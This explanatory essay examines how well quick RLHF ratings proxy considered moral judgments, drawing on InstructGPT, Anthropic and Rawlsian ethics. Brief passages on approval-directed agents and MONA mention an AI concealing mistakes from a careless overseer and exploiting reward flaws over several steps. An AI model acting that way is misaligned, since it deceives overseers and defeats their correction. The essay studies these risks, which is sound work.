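# How well quick human ratings stand in for considered moral judgments in AI training

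## How quick human ratings are collected and turned into training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its outputs. People compare or score the outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down in advance what a good output is. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the approach to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011, and to the older problem that designers who write a reward by hand often reward the wrong thing. By 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, were using RLHF to turn language models into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions.

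Raters typically spend seconds or a few minutes on each item. A *quick rating* is a score, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, given in that time without any required reflection. A *considered judgment* is the moral judgment a person holds after adequate information and thought, under conditions that favour good judgment. When an answer touches on harm, fairness or how someone ought to act, developers want to know the considered judgment but mostly collect quick ratings. The quick rating serves as a *proxy*, an easily measured substitute for what they want to know. How good a proxy it is depends partly on human psychology, and also on what the rating records and how much of that training preserves.

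### From the screen to the model

In a made-up example, a user writes that her father is 81, has had two minor accidents this year and refuses to stop driving. She asks whether she should disable his car without telling him. A rater sees two responses side by side. Response A explains how to do it and suggests an excuse. Response B recommends a frank conversation and a medical driving assessment first. The rater reads all or part of them and clicks on B. This click adds one *preference label* to the database, which consists of the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice.

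The label doesn't record why the rater preferred B. She may think it wrong to deceive a parent about his own car. She may also have found A curt, liked B's layout, or stopped reading A after two lines.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such labels to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors first wrote example answers, and a language model learned to imitate them from about 13,000 training prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative responses to some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a response to a prompt. In the last stage, the model trained on example answers wrote new responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement-learning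 algorithm adjusted the model that wrote them to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage used the reward model's scores in place of new human ratings.

One brake limits the process. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit, used this as the full reward for a summary y of a post x:

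R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]

The first term is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the model under training is to write y with how likely it was before reinforcement learning began, and β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting away. The penalty keeps outputs close to the kind of text the reward model has already seen. Within that limit, a higher score is always better, so a systematic error in the ratings becomes part of the training goal.

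### What each kind of rating records

Comparisons are only one way to collect human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues list ten kinds, including corrections, comments in plain language and signals that people give unintentionally.

A thumbs-up records that one person approved of one response. The rater has no second response to compare it with, so a thumbs-up can mean "excellent" or merely "no complaints". A numerical score, such as the 1–7 scale for overall quality in the InstructGPT work, adds degree, but it also adds a source of error, since two people who think equally well of a response may score it differently. A pairwise comparison avoids that problem because the rater only chooses the better of two responses, but it doesn't record how good either one is. A rater who finds both responses objectionable still has to pick one, and the label is the same as if she had admired it.

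In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought the method to modern neural networks, Christiano, Leike and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains and they were equally useful for learning. It is less clear whether comparisons are also more reliable. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which comparisons varied less between raters than scores did, and a recent study that found the two about equally reliable.

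Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine responses gives 36 preference labels, all of which depend on the same person's reading of the same prompt. The labels were so closely correlated that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were separate observations, and they had to train on each ranking as a block instead.

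### From choices to scores

A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess also use the difference in players' points to predict who wins.

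If 70% of raters choose A, setting P to 0.7 gives a score gap of r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gap has meaning, so adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction. This is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

Training reaches this value by giving the reward model a penalty of −log P for each label, where P is the probability it assigned to the response the rater chose. If the model assigns A a probability of q, seven labels for A and three for B produce a total penalty of −7 log q − 3 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.7. Real datasets seldom contain ten labels for one pair, however. Both OpenAI teams usually collected one label per pair, to save money or to cover more pairs. The reward model therefore has to estimate the 70% from similar pairs, using whatever measure of similarity it has learned.

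The formula doesn't account for how long or how carefully raters thought. If a hundred raters each spend an hour on the car question and seventy settle on the same response, that response gets 70% of the choices and the gap is 0.85. The result is the same if forty of a hundred raters choose that response at a glance and the other sixty click at random, thirty each way.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people keep making mistakes even when one option is plainly better. Under that assumption, a 70% share implies a gap of about 0.96. But they used the same 10% for every rater and every question, however long the answer took.

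Some of the missing information was available. A screenshot of the InstructGPT labelling page shows a counter for total time. In their summary project, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers mark their confidence on a 9-point scale. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's early account of the method, asked raters how strong each preference was. They dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Ignoring hesitation had some practical justification, because low-confidence labels in the summary project were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but leaving them out made the model worse. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded the pair when the person could not compare the two clips. Discarding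 such pairs loses little when people are comparing video clips, but on a moral dilemma, "I can't choose between these" may be the conclusion someone reaches after careful thought.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the Bradley-Terry formula fits raters' choices by plotting how often raters had chosen the higher-scoring response against the size of the score gap. Reward models trained only on helpfulness followed the formula's curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harm were slightly under-confident. So a reward model can predict raters' quick choices well, at least on material like its training data. This kind of calibration curve doesn't measure whether raters would stand by those choices after an hour's thought.

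### How long raters take and how often they agree

Christiano and colleagues report the clearest and shortest published rating time. Their contractors read one or two sentences of instructions, then took 3 to 5 seconds on the average query to compare clips of simulated robots or Atari games. Each clip was one or two seconds long.

Comparing text takes longer. Stiennon and colleagues report "thousands of labeler hours" for their training set and released about 65,000 comparisons. Even 2,000 hours would average just under two minutes per comparison, including the time labellers spent writing down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post. Each comparison therefore took more than a click, but still only minutes. Labellers were asked throughout which summary was better.

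Reading time alone is a poor measure of care, as de Langis and colleagues found when they tracked how people read 1,000 prompts with paired responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They blurred the text, so participants had to move a mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each pair, and items averaged 356 words. In 54% of trials the participant went back to a section after leaving it, most often to the response they ended up choosing. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between raters, and longer reading with lower agreement. People probably spend longer on pairs that are hard to separate, in which case a slow rating may reflect a difficult question more than a thoughtful rater. The study did not assign reading times, and the blurring may have changed how people read.

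Agreement figures are easier to find. In the oldest of the language projects, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four texts, so random clicking would produce 25% agreement, compared with 50% for a choice between two. The last column of the table therefore rescales the results so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement.

| Source | Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Distance covered |
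|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Best of four texts, by sentiment | Researchers and hired labellers | 38% | 17% |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Best of four summaries | Researchers and hired labellers | 46% | 28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Labellers with each other | 72% | 44% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Researchers and labellers | 77% | 54% |
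| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to varied prompts | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% | 45% |
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two chat responses | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 26% |

The tasks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Supervision probably explains part of the rise in agreement after 2019, since Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. But a second, unscreened group of InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. The type of task also affects agreement. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, agreement among sixteen graduates who had passed a qualifying exam ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types.

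Some of the disagreement is *random noise*, error with no consistent direction, which averaging reduces. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority view of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Discussion helped more: the researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons when they judged alone, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but it can also lead people to fall in line, and we can't tell from the figure how much each contributed. Labellers can also check a summary against the original post, but they have no equivalent source for the car question.

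High agreement among raters would not show that their ratings are accurate either. If every rater has the same hasty reaction, they agree perfectly, but the error is a *systematic shift*, which pushes ratings in one direction and cannot be removed by averaging. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* similarly points out that when the same pool of labellers both trains and grades a model, a good grade shows that the model has learned to satisfy them, but their ratings may still miss what the researchers care about.

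### Ratings of moral content and ratings of quality

Very few of these ratings were direct moral judgments. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors tag their prompts, and 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts were tagged "requests moral judgment". Another tag, for requests for opinionated content, applied to 7.7%. Moral questions come up more often than the 1.1% suggests, because many requests for practical advice contain one, as the car question does. Still, most of the work was drafting, brainstorming and answering questions.

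In evaluation, contractors scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked separate boxes for whether a response gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected class or expressed a moral judgment. Those boxes come close to recording moral content separately from other qualities. The reward model, however, learned from the rankings, which combine moral content with everything else that makes one response better than another.

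The instructions set how raters should weigh the criteria against each other, and they changed during the project. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. On the car question, a rater who followed both sets of instructions could have chosen A in one phase and B in the other without changing her mind. Under the final instructions, raters were still supposed to favour a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low, so what looks like a rating of quality includes a moral trade-off. The team had also tried asking raters directly whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower items, which they call proxy criteria.

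Bai and colleagues collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harm. For the first, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response. The initial collection held 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harm, and later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harm. Because the datasets were separate, the researchers could test a reward model trained mainly on one quality against choices about the other, and it did much worse than chance. This is partly due to the design, since the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is bound to be harmful. But it also shows how hard it is to tell from a single vote for the "better" response which quality the rater had in mind.

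Even the harm labels recorded first impressions. The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let crowdworkers interpret the word "as they see fit", because it believed human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to put into rules. The team also did not expect raters to check much, and raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work. When the team was picking its regular workers, roughly twenty people supplied about 80% of the data, so these intuitions belonged to a small group who mostly did piecework.

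### Where human ratings enter now

Harm was the first area in which human labels were replaced. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, used labels from an AI model that applied a list of written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. Its stated aim was to make human supervision more efficient and better targeted, not to remove it entirely. With this method, people make moral judgments earlier, when they write the principles, which they can do slowly. The model then applies each principle to a given pair of responses. Another part of training now relies on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, but no program can check the answer to a moral question such as whether it is right to disable a father's car.

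*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website that still relies on human votes. Anyone can put a question to two unnamed AI models and say which did better. By February 2026 the site had gathered more than 250,000 votes on whole conversations, as well as reactions to single messages. The developers regard these as distinct signals, but both feed one public leaderboard built on the Bradley-Terry formula. Visitors are unpaid and need no account, and the site is designed to keep effort to a minimum. About 6% of the topic tags concern politics and government, and another 7% society and human rights, so visitors rate answers on moral and political subjects the same way they rate homework help. The government publishes the data for others to use in training and evaluation, with limits on training use where the responses came from proprietary models.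 In a survey of people who had requested access, eight of the 25 who replied (32%) were using the data to train models. These figures don't show how much weight commercial laboratories give to human votes in their own current models.

Researchers also use human ratings as the standard for checking AI judges. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, which is much closer to an ethical question than summary quality is. AI models score the responses, and to check those scores, 468 online workers assessed 900 responses, each about five times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, an individual worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The AI judge, OpenAI's o3, matched the workers' average more closely, at 0.58. When o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3, and they suggested that the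 workers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on each task.

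## What makes a moral judgment considered

Asking raters to slow down only helps if slower judgments are better, and moral questions have no answer key for checking whether they are. Most discussions of this problem start with the American philosopher John Rawls, who tried twice to say which of a person's moral judgments should count as evidence about right and wrong.

### Rawls's conditions

Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) begins with the people who judge. A competent judge has ordinary intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides and tries to take his own prejudices into account. He also has what Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge. He imagines each of the conflicting interests as if it were his own, and he doesn't judge their worth by his own preferences.

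Rawls then sets seven conditions that a competent judge's verdict must meet to count as considered.

| Condition (1951) | Rawls's reason | A ten-second rating by a paid contractor |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict has no foreseeable consequences for the judge | Fear obstructs justice | Partly met: contractors can lose work for poor performance |
| The judge gains nothing personally | So does partiality | Partly met: no stake in the answer, but piecework rewards speed |
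| The conflict of interests is real and preferably familiar | People have had a chance to reflect on such problems | Varies: raters invent some of the prompts themselves |
| Careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and everyone concerned gets a hearing | Without the facts, a just verdict is luck | Not met |
| The judge feels certain | Verdicts that seem wrong even to the judge are less worth studying | Sometimes recorded |
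| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, at different times | Disagreement among competent people undermines confidence | Partly met, at best |
| Conscious use of ethical principles does not determine the verdict | A verdict derived from a principle cannot test it | Depends on the instructions |

Under his agreement condition, Rawls counts none of the judges' verdicts as considered if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know. Many contested moral questions would then have no considered judgments.

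Rawls shortened his test two decades later in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999). He defines considered judgments as those people make in conditions that favour their sense of justice, where the common excuses for a mistake don't apply. The person has the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Rawls sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain. The definition no longer requires agreement with others, so two people can hold opposite considered judgments about the same case.

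The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports an objection to excluding hesitant judgments. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that a weakly held judgment may well not survive reflection, but that this is no reason to discard it beforehand. In the entry's example, a person with far-right commitments feels some faint pull towards equality. If he discards his uncertain judgments, he loses the ones that might have led him to correct his views. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to drop labels from unsure raters.

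### Why "considered" does not mean "slow"

The last condition in the table is Rawls's requirement that a considered judgment be "intuitive with respect to ethical principles", meaning that it must not come from deliberately and systematically applying an ethical theory. Rawls distinguished intuitive judgments from impulsive or instinctive ones. An intuitive judgment may follow a thorough inquiry and much thought about the effects of each decision, and it may even rest on a common-sense rule, such as keeping promises.

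Rawls wanted to avoid circularity. He hoped to discover moral principles by finding out which ones are implicit in competent people's judgments. If a utilitarian calculates her verdict on every case, her verdicts will always agree with utilitarianism, so they can't test it.

A contractor who spends an hour working through a company's guidelines is in a similar position. She took her time, but her label isn't considered in the 1951 sense. Developers can learn from it how the guidelines apply to a case, which they may well want to know, but not whether the guidelines are right. By contrast, a hospice nurse who has talked with hundreds of bereaved relatives might judge a chatbot's condolences soundly within a minute, because she did most of the reflecting years ago. She would still have to read the whole reply and know the facts.

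*A Theory of Justice* omits the intuitive condition from its definition, and by 1974 Rawls accepted considered judgments at every level of generality, from single cases to abstract principles. Neither version specifies a length of time, but time matters because inquiry, imagination and second thoughts all require it.

### Reflective equilibrium

Judgments made in good conditions can still be wrong, and Rawls's *Outline* gives an example. People often blame someone for a trait that person could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When shown that this blame conflicts with a rule they accept, many withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

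*A Theory of Justice* turns this into a method. A person starts with the convictions she is surest of, such as Rawls's examples that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. She looks for principles that would produce those verdicts, then applies them where she is less sure, for instance to the distribution of wealth. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them, and no rule decides in advance which one. Even her firmest convictions are open to revision, so Rawls calls them "provisional fixed points". She reaches *reflective equilibrium* when her principles and judgments agree, though a new case can upset it.

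In narrow reflective equilibrium, a rater considers only principles that roughly match what she already thinks, and she ends up with a tidier form of her existing views. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and her views may change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy needs the wide version and doubted that anyone could complete it. A *deliberated label*, one that a rater gives after a stated procedure of reflection, therefore records her judgment partway through the process.

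### One reply, rated twice

In a made-up case, a woman tells a chatbot that her father died of a stroke on Tuesday. He had phoned her that morning, slurring his words. She thought he was tired and told him to lie down. She asks whether he would have lived if she had called an ambulance. The chatbot answers that he possibly would have, that stroke treatment works best in the first hours, and that many people miss the signs.

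A contractor reads this in ten seconds and rates it 2 out of 7 because it offers no condolences and "possibly" is a brutal way to begin.

Later the contractor rates the reply again, after spending twenty minutes thinking about the daughter's interests. She checks the claim about treatment, which is correct. She imagines having made that phone call herself. The daughter asked a direct question, and a doctor will probably tell her the answer eventually. A reassuring "no" would then turn out to have been a lie. But the daughter may be alone tonight, and "possibly" may be the only word she takes in.

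The contractor's first reaction suggests the principle that comfort comes first with the bereaved. She tests it on the case of a widow who asks whether her children could have inherited her husband's illness, and finds that she would want the truth to come first there. So she narrows the principle to being gentle in choosing what to say first, while saying nothing false. By that standard, the reply is honest and its last sentence offers the daughter some real relief from guilt, but it says things in the wrong order, so she gives it a 4.

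Another careful rater might stay at 2 because she thinks the danger to someone in that state outweighs the value of an immediate answer. Her 2 would be a considered judgment, but it would look the same in the database as a 2 given in ten seconds. The difference between quick and considered judgments matters more when raters compare two responses. If the alternative response is warm and falsely says that nothing could have saved him, the contractor would probably choose it after ten seconds, but would choose the blunt reply later.

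### What a better-informed self would want

Some philosophers take the standard from an idealized version of the person whose interests are at stake, rather than from the judge. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account drinking them is good for him.

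Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a related account of what people have reason to do. A person's ideal self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made its desires coherent through a process Smith modelled on reflective equilibrium. The person has reason to do what this ideal self would advise, which may differ from what the ideal self would do. Smith's example is a squash player who is furious after a defeat. If he were calm, he would cross the court and shake his opponent's hand. But his calm self would advise him to leave, because while he is this angry he might hit someone if he got close.

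Rawls's judge is an ordinary person in good conditions, which researchers can at least try to create. But they cannot recruit a fully informed adviser. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that it is far from clear how to put a family of such ideals into practice, including what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection.

The accounts also concern different people. Rawls's is about the contractor's judgment of how a chatbot should answer, while Railton's test is about what the daughter would want for herself if she knew everything relevant, including how her grieving self would take the word "possibly". The contractor spent her twenty minutes partly trying to guess this, and she could guess wrong however long she took.

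### Approval after reflection as a target for AI

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, proposed that an AI system could aim directly at reflective approval. The system would estimate the rating its human overseer would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then take the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this an *approval-directed agent*, in contrast to a goal-directed one, which picks actions for the outcomes it expects.

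In chess, an approval-directed AI, Arthur, plays moves that his overseer, Hugh, would think good, so he can't use a brilliant move that Hugh would fail to appreciate. But this keeps Hugh's job manageable. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* points out that if "good" means what someone would like on reflection, judging a whole future that may span billions of years takes extreme reflection. Judging one action takes far less. Christiano preferred to imagine what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk, because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities unpredictably.

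The form of the rating matters too. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur drives across, since crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh needs a scale that shows how bad a collapse would be, which a choice between two responses doesn't provide.

In ordinary RLHF, a reward model trained on ten-second clicks learns to predict those clicks, not considered judgments. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a set of slides from the University of Oxford, Evans writes h(x; t) for a person's guess about x after time t, and h*(x) for her judgment after long deliberation, for instance five days. The system should aim to predict h*, and quick judgments, like other easily collected signals such as advertising revenue, are only evidence for it. Slow judgments take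 a long time to collect. One could take five hours, according to a page also titled *Predicting Slow Judgments* from Ought, the research organization that worked with Evans. The project's solution was to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones.

Christiano thought a careless overseer would do limited damage. If Hugh rated actions superficially, Arthur would behave half-heartedly, and people would soon notice, unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake. Evans was less optimistic. He thought that optimizing a quick signal may at first produce results that slow judgment would approve, but he expected the two to diverge eventually. The grieving daughter's case gives some reason to doubt that people would notice so soon, because a quick rater can approve a warm but false answer without meaning to conceal anything, and the answer doesn't look half-hearted.

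The idea is still in use. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which optimizes single actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good. MONA is meant to prevent a system from exploiting flaws in its reward over several steps, so much depends on how sound that human sense is.

### The argument for quick ratings as a proxy

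Spelled out, the case for letting quick ratings stand in for considered judgments needs three premises:

1. Raters have considered judgments about what they rate.
2. Their quick ratings track those judgments.
3. The errors that remain cancel out when developers combine many ratings.

*Having a judgment to track.* Few people have already thought about stroke, guilt and chatbots, so the premise that raters have a judgment to track is only plausible if it means that they would reach one if they reflected. It fails if a rater has no view but clicks anyway (a *non-attitude*), or forms a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind (a *constructed preference*), and reflection would not lead her to anything more definite. It also fails when two options are good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a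 choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedoms.

A quick rating fails to track the rater's considered judgment when it is influenced by things she would discount on reflection, or leaves out things she would care about. High average agreement can hide these failures. If most prompts are routine, her quick ratings could match her considered judgment on nine prompts in ten and still be wrong on most of those that raise a moral question.

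The pilot study in Evans's slides gives an example of tracking how judgments change with more time, though on factual questions. Participants judged numerical estimates, such as whether a bushpig weighs less than 99 kilograms, and the truth of political statements, answering each question several times with increasing time limits. On the estimates, accuracy rose from 59% at 5 seconds to 79% at up to 320 seconds, against a base rate of 51%. On the political statements, it rose from 56% at 20 seconds to 65% at up to 540 seconds, against a base rate of 52%. On the political task, participants' answers moved from one side of 50% to the other in 12% of cases at the first extension of time and in 5% at the last.

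Quick answers contained some information, and slower ones contained more. But on the political statements, confidence grew faster than accuracy, so answers given more time scored worse on a measure that penalizes misplaced confidence. The study scored answers against a key from either a computer script or the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A test of moral judgment would have to compare people's answers with their own later views, which the study didn't do.

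Taking the majority judgment can cancel out raters' random errors, but not a bias they share. Suppose 101 raters judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of choosing what she would choose on reflection. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Adding raters moves the first figure closer to 100% and the second closer to 0%.

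In his 1951 paper, Rawls also expected individual predilections to cancel out across many people and cases. But he had already excluded people who were uninformed, frightened or self-interested, and developers who average quick ratings skip most of that filtering. Collecting more quick ratings won't expose an error that raters share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that choices alone can't distinguish a bias from an unusual preference, even for an observer who favours the simplest explanation. If nearly every rater marks down a response for lacking condolences, they may value condolences above honesty or they may have read too fast, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well.

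### Three doubts about reflection

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt questioned whether reflection changes moral judgments much. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he proposed the *social intuitionist model*, in which a moral verdict usually begins as an immediate feeling, and people then reason to justify it to others. He drew on interviews about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception. Interviewees who called this wrong named harms that the story had ruled out, and kept their verdict even after they ran out of reasons. If moral thinking generally works like this, twenty minutes of reflection would have helped the contractor defend her rating of 2 but would not have changed it.

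Haidt's model allows private reflection to change a verdict, though he thought this rare. It gives more influence to what other people say, which is a reason to prefer discussion to solitary thought. The incest story is also unusual because it is designed to remove the ordinary reasons for objecting. Rawls never required reasons to cause the judgment. In his 1951 account, a considered judgment states a felt preference in view of the facts and interests, without giving reasons, and its psychological causes are irrelevant to the method. But the verdict must respond to the facts, and researchers could check whether it does. If they changed the ambulance story so that no ambulance could have arrived in time, a considered rating of "possibly" should fall.

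According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers' moral judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people who know about such effects can compensate for them. That seems optimistic for an individual rater, who can't see an order effect in her own answers, but researchers can vary the order of cases between raters.

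A second doubt is that the result of reflection may depend on where it starts. Rawls conceded that a person's initial judgments, or the course of reflection itself, might affect where they end up, and he declined to speculate further. Someone who starts out firmly committed to random killing might still be committed to it in equilibrium. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon replies that we can trace two people's reflections back to the point where they diverged and ask which of them made the worse decision there. If neither did, he accepts that both views may be equally justified, and regards this as pluralism, not relativism. His reply defends the method, but it means developers cannot count on a group of raters having a single considered judgment to recover, or perhaps even on each rater having one. Where reflection leaves the verdict open, failing to predict it is hardly a flaw in a quick rating.

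It remains unclear whether explicit reasoning produces better judgments than trained intuition. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concluded that quick intuitions are trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to learn from and people have had long practice with good feedback. Experienced firefighters can meet those conditions. The hospice nurse meets them in part, since she sees how families respond to what she tells them, but a contractor never learns what happened to the daughter. The finding therefore supports fast judgments by experienced people on familiar cases, which Rawls's account already permits, but gives little support to ten-second ratings by generalists.

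### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI developers should not aim at preferences, even well-informed ones. "Preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. On their view, people form preferences by assessing options under concepts such as honesty and kindness and trading these off where they can. A label that records only the resulting decision is a poor guide to the next case. Someone who chose the warm reply to the daughter may generally put kindness above truth, or may not have noticed that the reply was false.

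Asking what people would prefer if they knew more corrects for mistaken beliefs, but some changes in values come from drift, deliberate choice, or getting used to oppressive or addictive circumstances. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and someone still has to decide which should count. The same problem can arise with considered judgments.

Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards that fit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer, and may put a user's deeper values above an immediate request. They add that RLHF already works partly this way. Annotators usually answer whether a response is helpful, truthful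 or harmless, so they are judging how good it is as a response of a certain kind, not how well it meets their own wishes as users.

This argument is persuasive about what the labels mean, and it answers the complaint that quick ratings merely add up contractors' tastes, but it doesn't make the ratings any easier to get right. Whether a good assistant would say "possibly" to a woman whose father died on Tuesday is itself a moral question, and a rater needs the facts and some sympathy to answer it. A rater who dislikes effusive condolences has to set that dislike aside, as Rawls's competent judge would, and in ten seconds may not recognize it as a personal preference.

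## Whether raters give the same answer twice

A quick rating is a poor guide to someone's considered judgment if the same person would have answered differently on another day. *Stability* is how often a person gives the same answer to the same question on different occasions. Researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer, since they only have to ask again. Rawls made something like it one of his conditions for considered judgments in 1951.

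Suppose a rater gives her usual answer to a two-option question 86% of the time, and her departures from it are random. If she is asked twice, she gives her usual answer both times with probability 0.86², or about 74%, and the other answer both times with probability 0.14², or about 2%, so her two answers match only about 76% of the time. If her usual answer is also her considered judgment, 86% of her answers express that judgment, which is the highest average rate possible for her. If her considered judgment is the other answer, only 14% do. Her stability therefore sets a maximum, but no minimum, for how often her quick answers match her considered judgment. Someone who has the same hasty reaction every time is perfectly stable and may disagree with her considered judgment every time.

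### The same kidney choices over ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. This is a moral judgment rather than a rating of AI output, but the format is close to preference labelling. Participants compared two options side by side and typically chose in five to seven seconds. They saw 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the left-right position of the patients and the order of their features to make people less likely to recognize a pair and repeat an answer from memory.

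The first study began with 30 people and the second with 82. Many dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the 600 questions. People who keep coming back for two weeks may be more conscientious than the average rater.

A participant's stability on a pair of patients is the percentage of times they made their more frequent choice when shown that pair repeatedly. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on the three pairs designed to be easy and 86% to 88% on the three controversial pairs. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain twenty years and had waited three. The two also differed in weight, dependents and ability to work. The researchers report that answers on controversial cases changed around 10–18% of the time, but the range is only about 10%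 to 14% for the four pairs that met their definition of controversial.

The averages hide large differences between people. Five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs, while a few split their choices almost evenly on a hard pair. The measure also makes undecided people look more consistent than they are. Someone who tossed a coin at each of twenty showings would score about 59% on average, because whichever patient they picked more often counts as their usual choice. Accidental clicks explain little of the inconsistency, since a pop-up window in the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

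Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and applied the models to every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, against 73% for models of two different people. This small gap is hard to interpret because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person each learned from only one. With much less data, the single-session models would agree less even if the person's judgments never changed. Even for an invented participant who followed fixed rules, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

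### Slow answers and close calls

Rushing does not seem to explain the changed answers. On the controversial pairs in the second study, participants took a median of 6 seconds when they gave their usual answer and 8 seconds when they departed from it. Excluding answers that took less than nine seconds also did not raise average stability across the six repeated pairs, which was 93.1% with those answers and 92.1% without them.

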